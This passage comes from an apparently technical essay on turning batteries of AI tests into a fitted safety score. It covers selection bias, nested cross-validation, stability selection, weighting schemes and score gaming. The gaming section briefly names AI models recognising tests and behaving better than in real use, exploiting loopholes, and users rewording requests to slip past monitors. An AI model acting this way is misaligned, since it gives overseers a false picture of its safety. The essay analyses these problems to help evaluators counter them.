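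Suppose an evaluator builds a separate score for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and all 20 scores are useless. She tests each one properly on 40 new AI models. If the results are independent, each correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.16, and the highest of the 20 will typically be about 0.30. Nested cross-validation can't correct for this, because it assesses each score without accounting for the other 19.

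Leaving out inconvenient cases has a similar effect. When Ambroise and McLachlan deleted six colon samples with doubtful labels, the estimated selection bias almost vanished. They note that this is unsurprising, because a rule will look accurate with almost any set of genes once the difficult cases are gone. An evaluator who drops an AI model because its users were unusual may have to score a similar one next year.

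To avoid selection bias, the evaluator should write down the outcome, the battery and the list of AI models before looking at any results, as Williams and colleagues did with their main hypothesis. If she tries several combinations, she should publish all of them.

### Nested cross-validation for threshold gradient descent

Suppose that the 40 AI models form eight families of five, and that the evaluator wants a score that works on unfamiliar families. She first fixes the step size, the maximum number of rounds and the values of τ to try, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The procedure is then:

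1. Set one family aside. This leaves seven families with 35 AI models.
2. Leave out one of the seven families as well. Rescale the signals using the other 30 AI models, and trace the path for each τ on those 30. After every round, record the squared error on the family left out in this step.
3. Repeat step 2 until each of the seven families has been left out once. Choose the τ and the number of rounds with the lowest total error.
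4. Rescale the signals using all 35 AI models, fit the score with the chosen settings, and predict the outcomes of the family from step 1.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for each of the eight families. The errors from step 4 give the accuracy estimate.
6. Choose τ and the number of rounds once more, leaving out each of the eight families in turn, and fit the final score on all 40 AI models.
7. Freeze the score. When companies release new AI models, run the selected tests on them, measure their outcomes, and compare these with the predictions.

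With 11 values of τ, this requires tracing 713 paths. At 1,000 rounds per path, that takes fewer than 30 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in minutes.

The eight scores from step 4 will usually contain different tests and thresholds. This is fine because the estimate in step 5 describes the whole procedure rather than any particular score. If the tests are useless, step 3 will often correctly choose zero rounds, which gives every AI model the same prediction. Cross-validation with preselected tests would rarely reach that result.

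The evaluator should be careful about how she summarises the errors. A score with zero rounds predicts the average outcome of the other families. This average is lowest when the family set aside has the highest outcomes, so the predictions have a negative correlation with the true values even though nothing has gone wrong. A safer summary is

1 − (squared error of the score) / (squared error of the training average)

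with both errors measured on the families set aside in step 1. It is zero for a score that does no better than the training average, and negative for one that does worse.

### What nesting cannot repair

Nested cross-validation removes the bias from selection and tuning, but its estimate is still imprecise when there are few AI models. Suppose the correlation between predictions and outcomes is 0.6. With 40 AI models, an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.35 to 0.77 if the models are unrelated. With the 12 AI models in the final test, it runs from 0.04 to 0.87. The 40 AI models are in fact related, so the estimate from nested cross-validation is less precise than the first interval suggests.

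Nesting also assumes that new AI models resemble the old ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that errors could grow several times larger on stronger AI models, an increase that no split of the old models would fully reveal. The test on later releases can detect such a change but not correct it.

If the evaluator dislikes the final test result, changes the score and tests it again on the same AI models, those models have become part of the fitting. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that even a large held-out set doesn't prevent this. They simulated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 noise signals and a random yes-or-no outcome. The analyst keeps a signal only if its correlation with the outcome has the same sign in both sets and is at least one standard deviation from zero in each.

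About 500 useless signals pass this check by chance. Each has a correlation of only about 0.015 with the outcome in the held-out set, but adding them up, with their signs, correctly classifies over 63% of the held-out cases and 50% of fresh cases.

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. When she submits a score, the algorithm compares its accuracy on the training set and the held-out set. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out accuracy with random noise added and counts that response against a fixed budget. The analyst therefore learns very little about the held-out cases, and in the simulation the algorithm prevented the false result.

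However, the algorithm needs a lot of data. Taken literally, the published proof requires about 1.1 million held-out cases to keep the reported accuracy of 20 scores within ten percentage points of their true accuracy with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the proof's values for direct use, and their simulation worked with 10,000 cases. It is feasible to collect that many conversations, but not that many AI models.

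Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, offer a simpler rule for competitions in which teams submit predictions repeatedly. The organiser publishes a new result only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Without such a rule, a team can submit random guesses, keep the ones that scored better than chance, and combine them by majority vote. The error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of held-out cases. With the Ladder, apart from a constant factor, it is at most

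(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

For 20 submissions and 12 AI models, this bound is 0.77. The error can never exceed 1, so the guarantee is useless at that size.

Reusing held-out data doesn't always cause much overfitting. Blum and Hardt found little when they reanalysed a real competition with 3,600 cases on the public leaderboard and 1,785 usable submissions. They suggest that people who only check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their best one are in effect already following the Ladder rule. A dozen held-out AI models are too few to reuse safely, so it is better to use each for only one test. Afterwards they can join the training data, and newly released models can serve as the next test.

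### Which selected tests to trust

An accurate score may still contain the wrong tests. According to *Outcome prediction based on microarray analysis*, two research groups used the same data to distinguish the same two types of leukaemia, but one selected 50 genes and the other eight. Ambroise and McLachlan also warn that repeating the selection on part of the data will generally recover only a few of the original genes.

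Ma and colleagues proposed a check for this when they adapted threshold gradient descent to the binormal AUC. They run the whole method, including cross-validation, on a random two thirds of the cases, and repeat this with new random draws, for example 1,000 times. The share of runs that select a signal is its *occurrence index*. On their colon and breast tumour data, many genes in the final score had a higher index than the genes left out, but most were below 0.50. The colon gene with the highest index wasn't in the final score.

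A useless test can also have a high index. In the example with 500 useless tests, the strongest one typically has a correlation of about 0.49. It would be among the ten best in roughly 70% of random subsets of 27 AI models, because each subset contains two thirds of the AI models that produced the chance correlation. With subsets of 20, it would be among the ten best in roughly 40%.

*Stability selection* uses subsets of half the cases and adds a limit on false discoveries. Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced it in *Stability Selection* (2008). The analyst runs the selection method on many random halves, and keeps the signals that at least a share π of the runs select. If each run selects q of p signals on average, and π is above one half, then

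expected number of useless signals kept ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) · p)

For a battery of 500 tests, the limits are:

| Tests selected per run | π = 0.6 | π = 0.75 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 25 | 10 | 6.3 |

With threshold gradient descent, the evaluator can control q by stopping each path when a set number of tests have entered the score. *Data-Adaptive Automatic Threshold Calibration for Stability Selection* (2025) shows how to estimate π from the data instead of picking it by hand. The evaluator then decides how many false selections to tolerate, and the formula gives the corresponding q.

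The limit assumes that the selection method does no worse than random guessing, which is easy to accept, and that every useless signal has the same chance of selection. The second assumption is unlikely to hold in a battery of AI tests, where some useless tests overlap with useful ones and others don't. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) calls the assumptions unachievable in practice, but reports that the limit was quite reliable in experiments with the lasso.

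The unequal chances may matter less than they seem to. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) argues that a "useless" signal is hard to call noise if it overlaps with a useful one so strongly that the method selects it more often than average. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) avoids the assumption by limiting the number of selected signals that the method would rarely choose, without dividing signals into useful and useless ones. This is a reasonable aim for an evaluator because a near-copy of a good test usually predicts well too.

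Overlapping tests cause a different problem, because they split the selections among themselves when τ is near 1. If ten near-copies of an important test are each selected in a tenth of the runs, none comes close to a π of 0.6, and stability selection drops them all. The evaluator should therefore also count how many runs select at least one test from the group.

Random errors in the test results can disturb the selection further. Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague (2026) warn in *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* that errors in the signals can bias the weights and make real relations harder to detect. A test with only 50 questions may give a noticeably different result when rerun, so the evaluator should repeat such tests before interpreting a low frequency.

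Related AI models weaken stability selection as well. A random half of the 40 AI models will usually contain members of every family, so the two halves aren't independent. Drawing whole families is better, but there are only 70 ways to choose four families out of eight, so the selection frequencies will be rough.

### Flaws that all the cases share

A method can also keep selecting the same signals for a bad reason. *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability* found that two ways of choosing genes were more stable than random choice but less accurate. Both tended to choose genes with a few extreme values, and their choices barely depended on which patients belonged to which group.

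Laboratory artefacts are harder to detect, because they can produce accurate predictions too. Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004) examined three early experiments in which one research group tried to diagnose ovarian cancer from mass spectra of blood proteins. In one experiment, regions of the spectra that contained only noise could separate the cancer samples from the normal ones, which suggests that the laboratory had processed the two sets of samples differently. Another experiment showed signs of a major change in procedure partway through. Signals that separated the samples well in one experiment did not do so in the others. Their analysis doesn't cover the prostate data that Friedman and Popescu used, so it gives no direct reason to doubt that dataset.

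Nested cross-validation would not have revealed the difference in processing. If a laboratory handles all the cancer samples one way and all the normal samples another way, the difference is present in every training and held-out portion. A score based on that difference will predict the held-out samples correctly, and stability selection will repeatedly pick the same signals.

The same could happen with conversations. Suppose an evaluator takes harmful conversations from an archive of incident reports and harmless ones from ordinary traffic, and the archive stores text in a slightly different format. A probe that reacts to the format would get a large weight and would seem to detect harm in every held-out conversation from the archive. In real use, the probe would be useless because all conversations have the same format.

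Baggerly and colleagues' use of the noise regions suggests that the evaluator could check her data by fitting a second score using only information that should be unrelated to harm, such as the storage format or the order in which reviewers graded the conversations. If this score predicts the outcome on held-out cases, the data have a flaw that could also explain the main score's accuracy. She can reduce the risk of such a flaw by drawing harmful and harmless conversations from the same source and having reviewers grade them in random order. The strongest check is to test the frozen score on conversations that a different team collected and graded.

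## Fitted weights compared with equal, prescribed and latent-ability weights

The fourth premise is that the fitted weights beat simple ones. An evaluator who just adds up standardised test results has no weights to estimate, so she can't overfit them, however few AI models she has.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In the earlier example with three signals, the best possible weights are about (0.46, 0.16, 0.20), and they explain 40.5% of the variation in the outcome, compared with 39.1% for equal weights. The two sets of weights look very different, but the resulting scores have a correlation of 0.98.

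The evaluator also has to estimate the best weights, and errors in those estimates can more than cancel that 1.4-point gain. If the signals and the outcome follow a normal distribution, least-squares weights fitted to 40 unrelated AI models explain on average 33.8% of the variation in the outcome among new models. An equally weighted score, which requires estimating only one slope, explains 35.9%. The fitted weights start to explain more than equal weights at about 92 AI models.

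Weights near the best ones give almost the same predictions, which Dawes (1979) calls a "flat maximum" in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. The sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 even when X and Y are uncorrelated, and 0.99 when X and Y have a correlation of 0.9. The choice of weights therefore matters least when tests are highly correlated.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, tried to bound the loss from equal weighting. His theorem states that for k uncorrelated signals whose true weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, giving every signal a weight of 0.5 loses less than k/96 of the outcome's variance on average. The proof omits a factor of two, and the correct figure is k/48. The theorem also only works for a small number of signals. When signals are uncorrelated, the share of variance explained is the sum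 of the squared weights, so four typical weights from that range would explain more than 100%, which is impossible. The theorem therefore does not support averaging 500 tests.

Dawes's evidence from real predictions is more useful. The table shows correlations with the outcome. "Experts' weights" come from a regression fitted to the experts' judgements.

| Prediction | Cases × signals | Experts | Experts' weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, cross-validated |
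|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 × 11 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' first-year grades (two groups of judges) | 90 × 10 | 0.33, 0.37 | 0.50, 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of students by their teachers | 111 × 3 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Fitted weights performed best only for the psychiatric patients, where there were 78 cases per signal. Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per signal before its weights outperform equal ones. By that rule, 500 tests would require 7,500 to 10,000 AI models, and 40 AI models would be enough to fit two or three weights. The rule is for ordinary regression, so a sparse method could work with fewer cases if only a few tests matter.

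Prescribed weights also did poorly in the table. The weights implicit in the experts' judgements did worse than equal weights every time, and about as well as random weights with the right signs. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing variables and knowing their direction, but bad at combining them. A panel of safety specialists might therefore do better to choose the tests and weight them equally.

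### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have the same problem when they combine several forecasts into one. Simple averages have repeatedly beaten more sophisticated combinations, a pattern Stock and Watson named the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. In *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Smith and Wallis (2009) attribute it to error in the estimated weights and support this with simulations and a reanalysis of Stock and Watson's data.

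Suppose two AI judges predict each AI model's rate of harm. Neither is biased, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the first judge's errors have a variance of 1. The combined prediction gives the first judge a weight of η and the second a weight of 1 − η. The best choice is

η = (v₂ − c) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

where v₁ and v₂ are the error variances and c is the covariance of the errors. Estimating η from n cases adds roughly 1/n of the best combination's error variance to the expected squared error. The last column shows how many cases it takes for the fitted weight to repay that cost.

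| Second judge's error variance | Best η | Error variance, best η | Error variance, equal weights | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.750 | fitting never pays |
| 1.2 | 0.59 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 90 |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.882 | 0.931 | 18 |
| 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.946 | 1.104 | 6 |

Equal weights are hard to beat when the judges are about equally good, but not when one is much worse. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, similarly argues that estimation error explains why equal weights often beat fitted ones only if the best possible weights would be little better than equal weights. The review cites work by Elliott showing that the possible gain is often too small to make up for the error. The loss of accuracy from estimation error also grows with the number of weights. Ten judges have nine free weights, and estimating all nine loses about nine times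 as much accuracy as estimating one.

Estimation error may not be the whole explanation. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reports that researchers also blame changes over time in the process that generates the data. AI evaluation seems to have a similar problem. In the trial by Bowyer and colleagues, fitted weights beat a plain average on AI models like those used for fitting, but did much worse than the average on stronger models.

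Psychologists still disagree about how often simple weights predict better than fitted ones. Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, drew small samples from large real and artificial datasets, fitted weights to each sample, and tested them on the whole dataset. They recommended equal weights, or weights proportional to each signal's correlation with the outcome, for almost any situation social scientists are likely to meet. *Simpler Isn't Better* reports instead that least squares predicted better in simulations designed to be realistic.

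At τ = 0, the first round of threshold gradient descent gives every signal a weight proportional to its correlation with the outcome, so correlation weights are already on the method's path. At τ = 0.5, the first round in the three-signal example changes only the weights of the two overlapping benchmarks, by almost the same amount, so the score is nearly an equal-weight average of the two. Cross-validation can therefore choose weights close to these simple ones if they predict best, though with 40 AI models it may not select them even when they do.

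### Weights from a latent ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index, whose weights come from the test scores alone, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Each score depends on three quantities:

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

- **C_m** is the ability of AI model m, and is the value that Epoch AI publishes as the index.
- **D_b** is the difficulty of benchmark b. An AI model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
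- **α_b** is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability around that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with WeirdML, which has the same difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so an AI model needs about 13 more points of ability to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and the same improvement takes about 35 points. ARC-AGI therefore separates AI models near its own level more sharply, while WeirdML distinguishes among a wider range of them.

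Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. It doesn't need an outcome because it calibrates the benchmarks against each other. It can compare two AI models that have never taken the same test if a third model shares a test with each of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, which filled about a fifth of the table. The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units, so Epoch AI now fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

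Although the formula is curved, the index is close to a composite score. For AI models with results on every benchmark, the estimated ability depends roughly on a weighted sum of the results, where the weight on each benchmark is

α_b / s_b²

and s_b is the benchmark's noise level. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would get about 2.6 times the weight. A benchmark thus earns a large weight by closely tracking the ability that the other benchmarks also measure.

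This makes the index unsuitable as a measure of safety. A test of willingness to help with fraud, for example, might have no relation to general ability. Its slope would then be close to zero, and the index would almost ignore it, even if it were the best predictor of harm in the battery. The current version also requires every slope to be positive. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that tests that reward refusing harmful requests can have strong negative correlations with tests that reward answering harmless ones, and a single ability with positive slopes can't represent both.

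The index also doesn't show whether more able AI models do more harm or less. To find out, the evaluator would need the outcome column, but she would only have to estimate one slope, rather than 500 weights, from her 40 AI models. Ho and colleagues did something similar with the "time horizon", a measure of how long people take to do the tasks that an AI model can complete. They fitted a line from ability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the AI models, and it had an R² of 0.85 on the rest. For the 18 single benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. A score can therefore predict something outside its battery without fitted weights, but the time horizon is another measure of ability, so it is much easier to predict than harm.

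A single ability score also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their ability scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Several Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

An extension from 2026 gives each AI model four abilities instead of one: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and performance on older question-answering tests. It also places groups of people on the same scales. Each benchmark has a separate weight for each ability, and a strong ability can compensate for a weak one. This version predicted left-out scores better than the single index. But only 6% of the table had entries, and repeated fits gave different abilities, so the researchers had to assume that experts do at least as well as average people on every ability and that new releases in a family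 tend to improve. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some of the older or smaller AI models differently.

Predicting harm from four abilities would be manageable with 40 AI models, since there would be ten models per weight. But harm may depend on some behaviour that none of the four abilities captures.

### How much the ranking depends on the weights

Sha and Zhao tested how much the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard depends on weighting its six benchmarks equally. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights, with every combination equally likely. The leader changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 AI models came first at least once. The leader changed in 12% of the draws when they kept the weights close to equal, and in 63% when the weights were very uneven. The leader under equal weights ranks 441st of 4,576 AI models on competition mathematics.

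Small changes to a composite score can change the leader, because the top AI models may be nearly tied. Dropping MMLU-Pro, which almost duplicates another benchmark, moved the leader to fourth place and shifted 1,477 AI models by more than 100 places, but nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten. Weights matter much more to a developer who wants to advertise first place than to an evaluator who wants to identify the worst tenth.

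Nearly equal weights can still order closely scored items differently than equal weights do. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rates benchmarks on three qualities and weights each quality by how much it varies and how little it overlaps with the other two. The resulting weights were 32.6%, 35.7% and 31.6%. The totals for SimpleQA and BrowseComp are so close, at 0.5857 and 0.5845, that exactly equal weights would reverse their order.

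Sha and Zhao also prove a limit on what one score can represent. If two tests have a correlation of ρ, no weighted sum with positive weights can have a correlation with both of them higher than

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

Equal weights reach this limit. The limit is 0.99 for two nearly identical tests with ρ = 0.96, but only 0.42 for the earlier correlation of −0.64 between competition mathematics and reasoning about long stories. A safety score that averages two conflicting refusal tests would likewise be a poor measure of either. But the limit doesn't apply to how well the score predicts an outcome. If harm depended on the sum of the two tests, the score could predict it perfectly while having a correlation of only 0.42 with each test.

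"Equal weights" can also mean several things. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten AI models in 48,540 simulated conversations, using 809 measures of helpful or harmful behaviour from 26 benchmarks. They calculated the results once with equal weight on every conversation and once with equal weight on every benchmark. On helpful behaviour, the order of the ten AI models was the same both ways. On avoiding harmful behaviour, it changed (figures are the percentage of conversations passed, with ranks in brackets):

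| AI model | Equal weight per conversation | Equal weight per benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4 (1) | 63.3 (1) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3 (2) | 58.5 (4) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3 (3) | 58.6 (3) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6 (4) | 59.3 (2) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8 (5) | 55.9 (5) |

Two of the 25 benchmarks with measures of harmful behaviour contribute 183 of the 349 measures. They get 52% of the weight when measures are weighted equally (middle column) and 8% when benchmarks are (last column). But weighting benchmarks equally gives a benchmark with one such measure, based on six conversations per AI model, as much weight as one with 109 measures and 654 conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues conclude that rankings will almost always depend on value judgements about what matters most.

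Dawes's example of a police decision shows when people can avoid that argument. Policymakers in Denver could not agree how to weight three properties of handgun ammunition, so two researchers suggested equal weights. All but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, and any sensible weights would have picked one of those eight. With hundreds of tests, almost every AI model will beat each of its rivals on at least one test, so the weights have far more influence.

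### Weights that resist duplicated tests

An equally weighted average counts a test twice if the battery contains it twice. Berriaud (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, looks for weights that avoid this. The method starts from the distance between each pair of tests and requires that similar tests share weight, that small changes in distance cause only small changes in weight, and that the weights treat all tests symmetrically. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) extends the approach to any measure of distance. It also proves that, for one class of such rules, removing a test must sometimes reduce the weight on another, even though we would normally expect the remaining tests to gain weight.

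Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, use a simpler rule. A language model converts each benchmark's description into a list of numbers, and the distance d between two lists gives a similarity:

k = e^(−d² / 2h²)

where h sets how close two descriptions must be to count as similar. The weight on a benchmark is one divided by the sum of its similarities to all benchmarks, including itself. An isolated benchmark has a sum of 1 and keeps its full weight. A benchmark with four exact copies has a sum of 5, so each of the five gets a fifth of the weight.

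A test of the new weighting rule used 148 benchmarks and 354 versions of AI models, and added four copies of one benchmark at a time. The copies moved ranks by an average of 0.63 places under the new rule, compared with 1.95 under equal weights with the same S-shaped curves linking scores to ability. With a plain average of standardised scores, ranks moved by 5.91 places. Rewording the copied descriptions raised the new rule's figure only to 0.96.

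Missing scores can reverse the benefit. If an AI model has a score on the original benchmark but none on the copies, that benchmark gets only a fifth of its intended weight in the model's composite score. When only a quarter of the AI models with an original score also had scores on the copies, ranks moved more under the new rule (0.76 places) than under equal weights (0.68). Calculating the similarities separately for each AI model, using only the benchmarks it has scores on, reduced the movement under the new rule to 0.15 places. An evaluator who runs all 500 tests on every AI model wouldn't have this problem.

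Lin and Lin's rule resists copying, which makes a ranking harder to distort, but it did not clearly improve predictions. When they used the rankings to predict results on left-out benchmarks, the differences in rank correlation between their rule and equal weights were −0.002 and +0.002.

In threshold gradient descent, the effect of copying a signal depends on τ. At τ = 1 with tiny steps, identical copies split the weight that one of them would have had, so the score doesn't change. At τ = 0, every copy moves in every round, so the group gains weight faster. If four copies of signal 3 are added to the three-signal example at τ = 0, then after three rounds with a step size of 0.1 the total weight on signal 3 is 0.175 instead of 0.054, while the first two weights are still 0.149 and 0.140. Signal 3's share of all the weight rises from 16% to 38%, compared with a rise from 33% to 71% under equal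 weights. If the evaluator runs the path to its end, the copies don't change the total weight on signal 3.

She can correct the early part of the path by multiplying each standardised signal by the square root of its weight under Lin and Lin's rule. For five copies, the multiplier is √(1/5), or about 0.45. At τ = 0, this restores the original score exactly. At higher thresholds, it also shrinks the copies' gradients, which makes them less likely to pass the threshold.

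When two tests are similar but not identical, Lin and Lin's rule reduces a test's weight because its description resembles the other's, while threshold gradient descent reduces it if the other test already explains the same part of the outcome. On BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, Lin and Lin found almost no relation between how similar two tests' descriptions were and how closely their results agreed after allowing for general ability. Two tests with similar descriptions may therefore provide separate evidence about harm, which Lin and Lin's rule would partly discard.

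### What equal weights take for granted

The case for equal weights assumes that someone has already chosen good tests and knows whether a high score on each should raise or lower the composite. Wainer's method starts by reversing signals where necessary and discarding any whose direction is unclear. For many AI tests, the direction is unclear. For example, an AI model that often refuses harmless requests could do less harm because it is cautious, or more harm because its developer trained it badly.

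Useless tests also damage an average much more than the results with good signals suggest. In Friedman and Popescu's simulation, the best possible weights explain 79% of the variation in the outcome. A plain average of all the signals would explain 65% with no noise signals, 42% with 900 of them and 9% with 9,900. An evaluator with 500 tests has to select tests before averaging them, and she can't tell from equal weights or a latent ability which ones relate to harm.

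This is the strongest reason to use the outcome, and it supports using it to select tests more than to fit their exact weights. If she selects tests by their correlation with the outcome and then averages them, she still has selection bias, as in the earlier example with ten useless tests.

Fitted weights are better suited to scoring conversations than to scoring AI models. An evaluator combining ten monitors could have thousands of labelled conversations, well above Dawes's 15 to 20 per signal. Monitors probably also differ more in quality than professional forecasts do, and the table of two judges shows how quickly fitting becomes worthwhile in that case. For 40 AI models and 500 tests, the evidence favours averaging a few well-chosen tests, unless a fitted score does better on AI models left out of the fitting.

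### Compromises between fitted and equal weights

The evaluator doesn't have to choose one or the other. A ridge penalty pulls weights towards zero, but she can pull them towards each other instead:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w₀ − Sᵢ)² + λ · Σⱼ (wⱼ − w̄)²

where w̄ is the average weight, and she has first reversed any signals that should count negatively. At a very large λ, all the weights are equal.

Shrinking the fitted weight partway toward equal weights can give a lower error than using either one. For the two judges with error variances of 1 and 1.2, and 40 cases, the fitted weight adds about 0.020 to the expected squared error of the best possible weight, and equal weights add 0.009. Moving 31% of the way from equal weights to the fitted weight adds only 0.006. The evaluator wouldn't know that 31% is the right amount, so she would have to choose the amount by cross-validation, which brings back some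 of the error.

Smith and Wallis support ignoring the correlations between the judges' errors, which also simplifies the fit. Each judge's weight is then inversely proportional to its error variance. In the same example, this gives the first judge a weight of 0.55 instead of the ideal 0.59 and captures about three quarters of the possible gain. Requiring non-negative weights also limits the fit, and it uses people's knowledge of whether a higher score should count for or against, which Dawes thinks they are good at supplying.

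With 500 tests, shrinking all the weights towards equality has the drawback that no test ever drops out. A more practical compromise is to start threshold gradient descent from a simple score instead of from zero:

1. Before looking at the outcomes, choose about ten tests that specialists consider relevant, and average them.
2. Fit a single slope from this average to the outcome.
3. Run threshold gradient descent on the residuals, with all 500 tests available.
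4. Choose τ and the number of rounds by cross-validation, with zero rounds as one of the options.

If the other tests add nothing, cross-validation will often choose zero rounds, and the evaluator keeps her simple average. If it chooses one or more rounds, she can use nested cross-validation to check whether the extra weights reduce the error on held-out AI model families.

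## What gaming does to a fitted score

The fifth premise is that the relation between the score and the outcome still holds once people act on the score. This premise fails if someone games the score, which means raising a signal without improving the outcome as the signal should indicate.

Selection bias is in the score as soon as the evaluator fits it, but gaming begins only when somebody learns about the score and reacts. Nested cross-validation can't reveal gaming of the score, because every AI model in the evaluator's table is older than the score. If developers have already gamed some of the individual tests, the fit will probably give those tests less weight, but a new score changes which tests are worth gaming.

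A signal can become misleading in at least four ways:

- A developer trains an AI model on questions like those in the test.
- A developer tests many versions and publishes only the best result.
- An AI model recognises the test and behaves better than it does in real use, a problem that came up with deployment simulation.
- An AI model finds a loophole, such as a published answer.

The last two don't require anyone at the company to want a misleading result.

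### How much gaming a score invites

Suppose a higher score means a safer AI model. A developer can raise signal j by eⱼ without making the AI model any safer, at a cost of cⱼeⱼ²/2, so small increases are cheap and large ones are expensive. If one point of score is worth one unit of cost, the developer maximises

Σⱼ wⱼeⱼ − Σⱼ cⱼeⱼ²/2

A little more effort on signal j gains wⱼ and costs cⱼeⱼ. The developer stops where the two are equal:

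eⱼ = wⱼ / cⱼ

The score then rises by

Σⱼ wⱼ² / cⱼ

Gaming raises a score more when the weight is concentrated in a few signals, because the increase depends on the squared weights. If every cost is 1 and the weights sum to 1, gaming raises a score with one signal by 1 and a score with ten equally weighted signals by 0.1.

This seems to favour a low τ, which spreads the weight over more tests. But if developers compete for rank, points are the wrong unit. An average of ten unrelated signals varies less between AI models than a single signal does, so each extra point moves an AI model past more of its rivals. If developers instead value standard deviations of the score, the rise in standard deviations is

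Σⱼ wⱼ² / (s²cⱼ)

where s is the standard deviation of the score before gaming. For ten unrelated signals, s² is 0.1 and the rise is 1, the same as for one signal. If every pair of signals has a correlation of 0.5, s² is 0.55 and the rise is 0.18. Spreading the weight therefore protects a ranking when the tests overlap but a developer has to game each one separately.

Tests that overlap may also share a weakness. Suppose ten tests all look for a standard refusal phrase, and a developer trains its AI model to begin every reply with that phrase. If this raises all ten signals by one standard deviation with the effort of raising one, the score rises by 1/0.55, or 1.8 standard deviations, compared with 1 if the score used a single test.

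In the earlier example with three signals, the score predicts harm, so developers want to lower it, but the arithmetic is the same. At τ = 1, the weights partway along the path were (0.30, 0, 0), and gaming would move the score by 1 standard deviation. At τ = 0, they were (0.30, 0.27, 0.14), and gaming would move the score by 0.56 standard deviations if each benchmark needs its own trick. If one trick works on both of the similar benchmarks, the score would move by 1.05 standard deviations, so the lower threshold gives no protection.

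### When gaming changes the ranking

If gaming is equally hard for all developers, all scores rise by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. The predicted rates of harm will be too low, but the evaluator can correct them by recalibrating the score on new outcomes.

Gaming distorts rankings when it is harder for some developers than for others. Suppose its difficulty is 1 for developer A and 4 for developer B, whose staff object to training on tests. With a single signal, A's score rises by 1 standard deviation and B's by 0.25, so A can overtake B even if A's model started up to 0.75 standard deviations behind. With ten signals that have pairwise correlations of 0.5 and must be gamed separately, A gains only 0.14 standard deviations on B.

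A pass mark creates a different incentive, because it pays to game the score only if the AI model would otherwise narrowly fail. Raising a score by G points costs at least

G² / (2 Σⱼ wⱼ²/cⱼ)

If passing is worth 0.5 units, a developer facing one signal with a cost of 1 will close a gap of up to 1 point. The evaluator could respond by raising the pass mark by 1 point. If all developers faced the same cost, exactly the AI models that deserved to pass would then pass, but their developers might have to game the score.

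In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) study this kind of contest. One player publishes a rule for classifying cases, and the other changes its data if the better result is worth the cost. For one class of cost functions, they give an efficient algorithm that finds a nearly optimal rule. For general cost functions, they prove that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. In either case, whoever writes the rule has to know the costs. The same contest occurs in conversations, where a user may keep rewording a harmful request until no monitor raises an alarm.

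A score can also do harm through the tests it leaves out. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others, so weak rewards or a fixed wage may work better. One of the paper's examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. If a sparse score uses 20 of 500 tests, a developer with a small safety team has a reason to neglect whatever the other 480 measure. Many of those 480 may be near-copies of tests in the score that were left out by chance, but some may cover harms too rare to affect the fit.

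### Publishing the best of many versions
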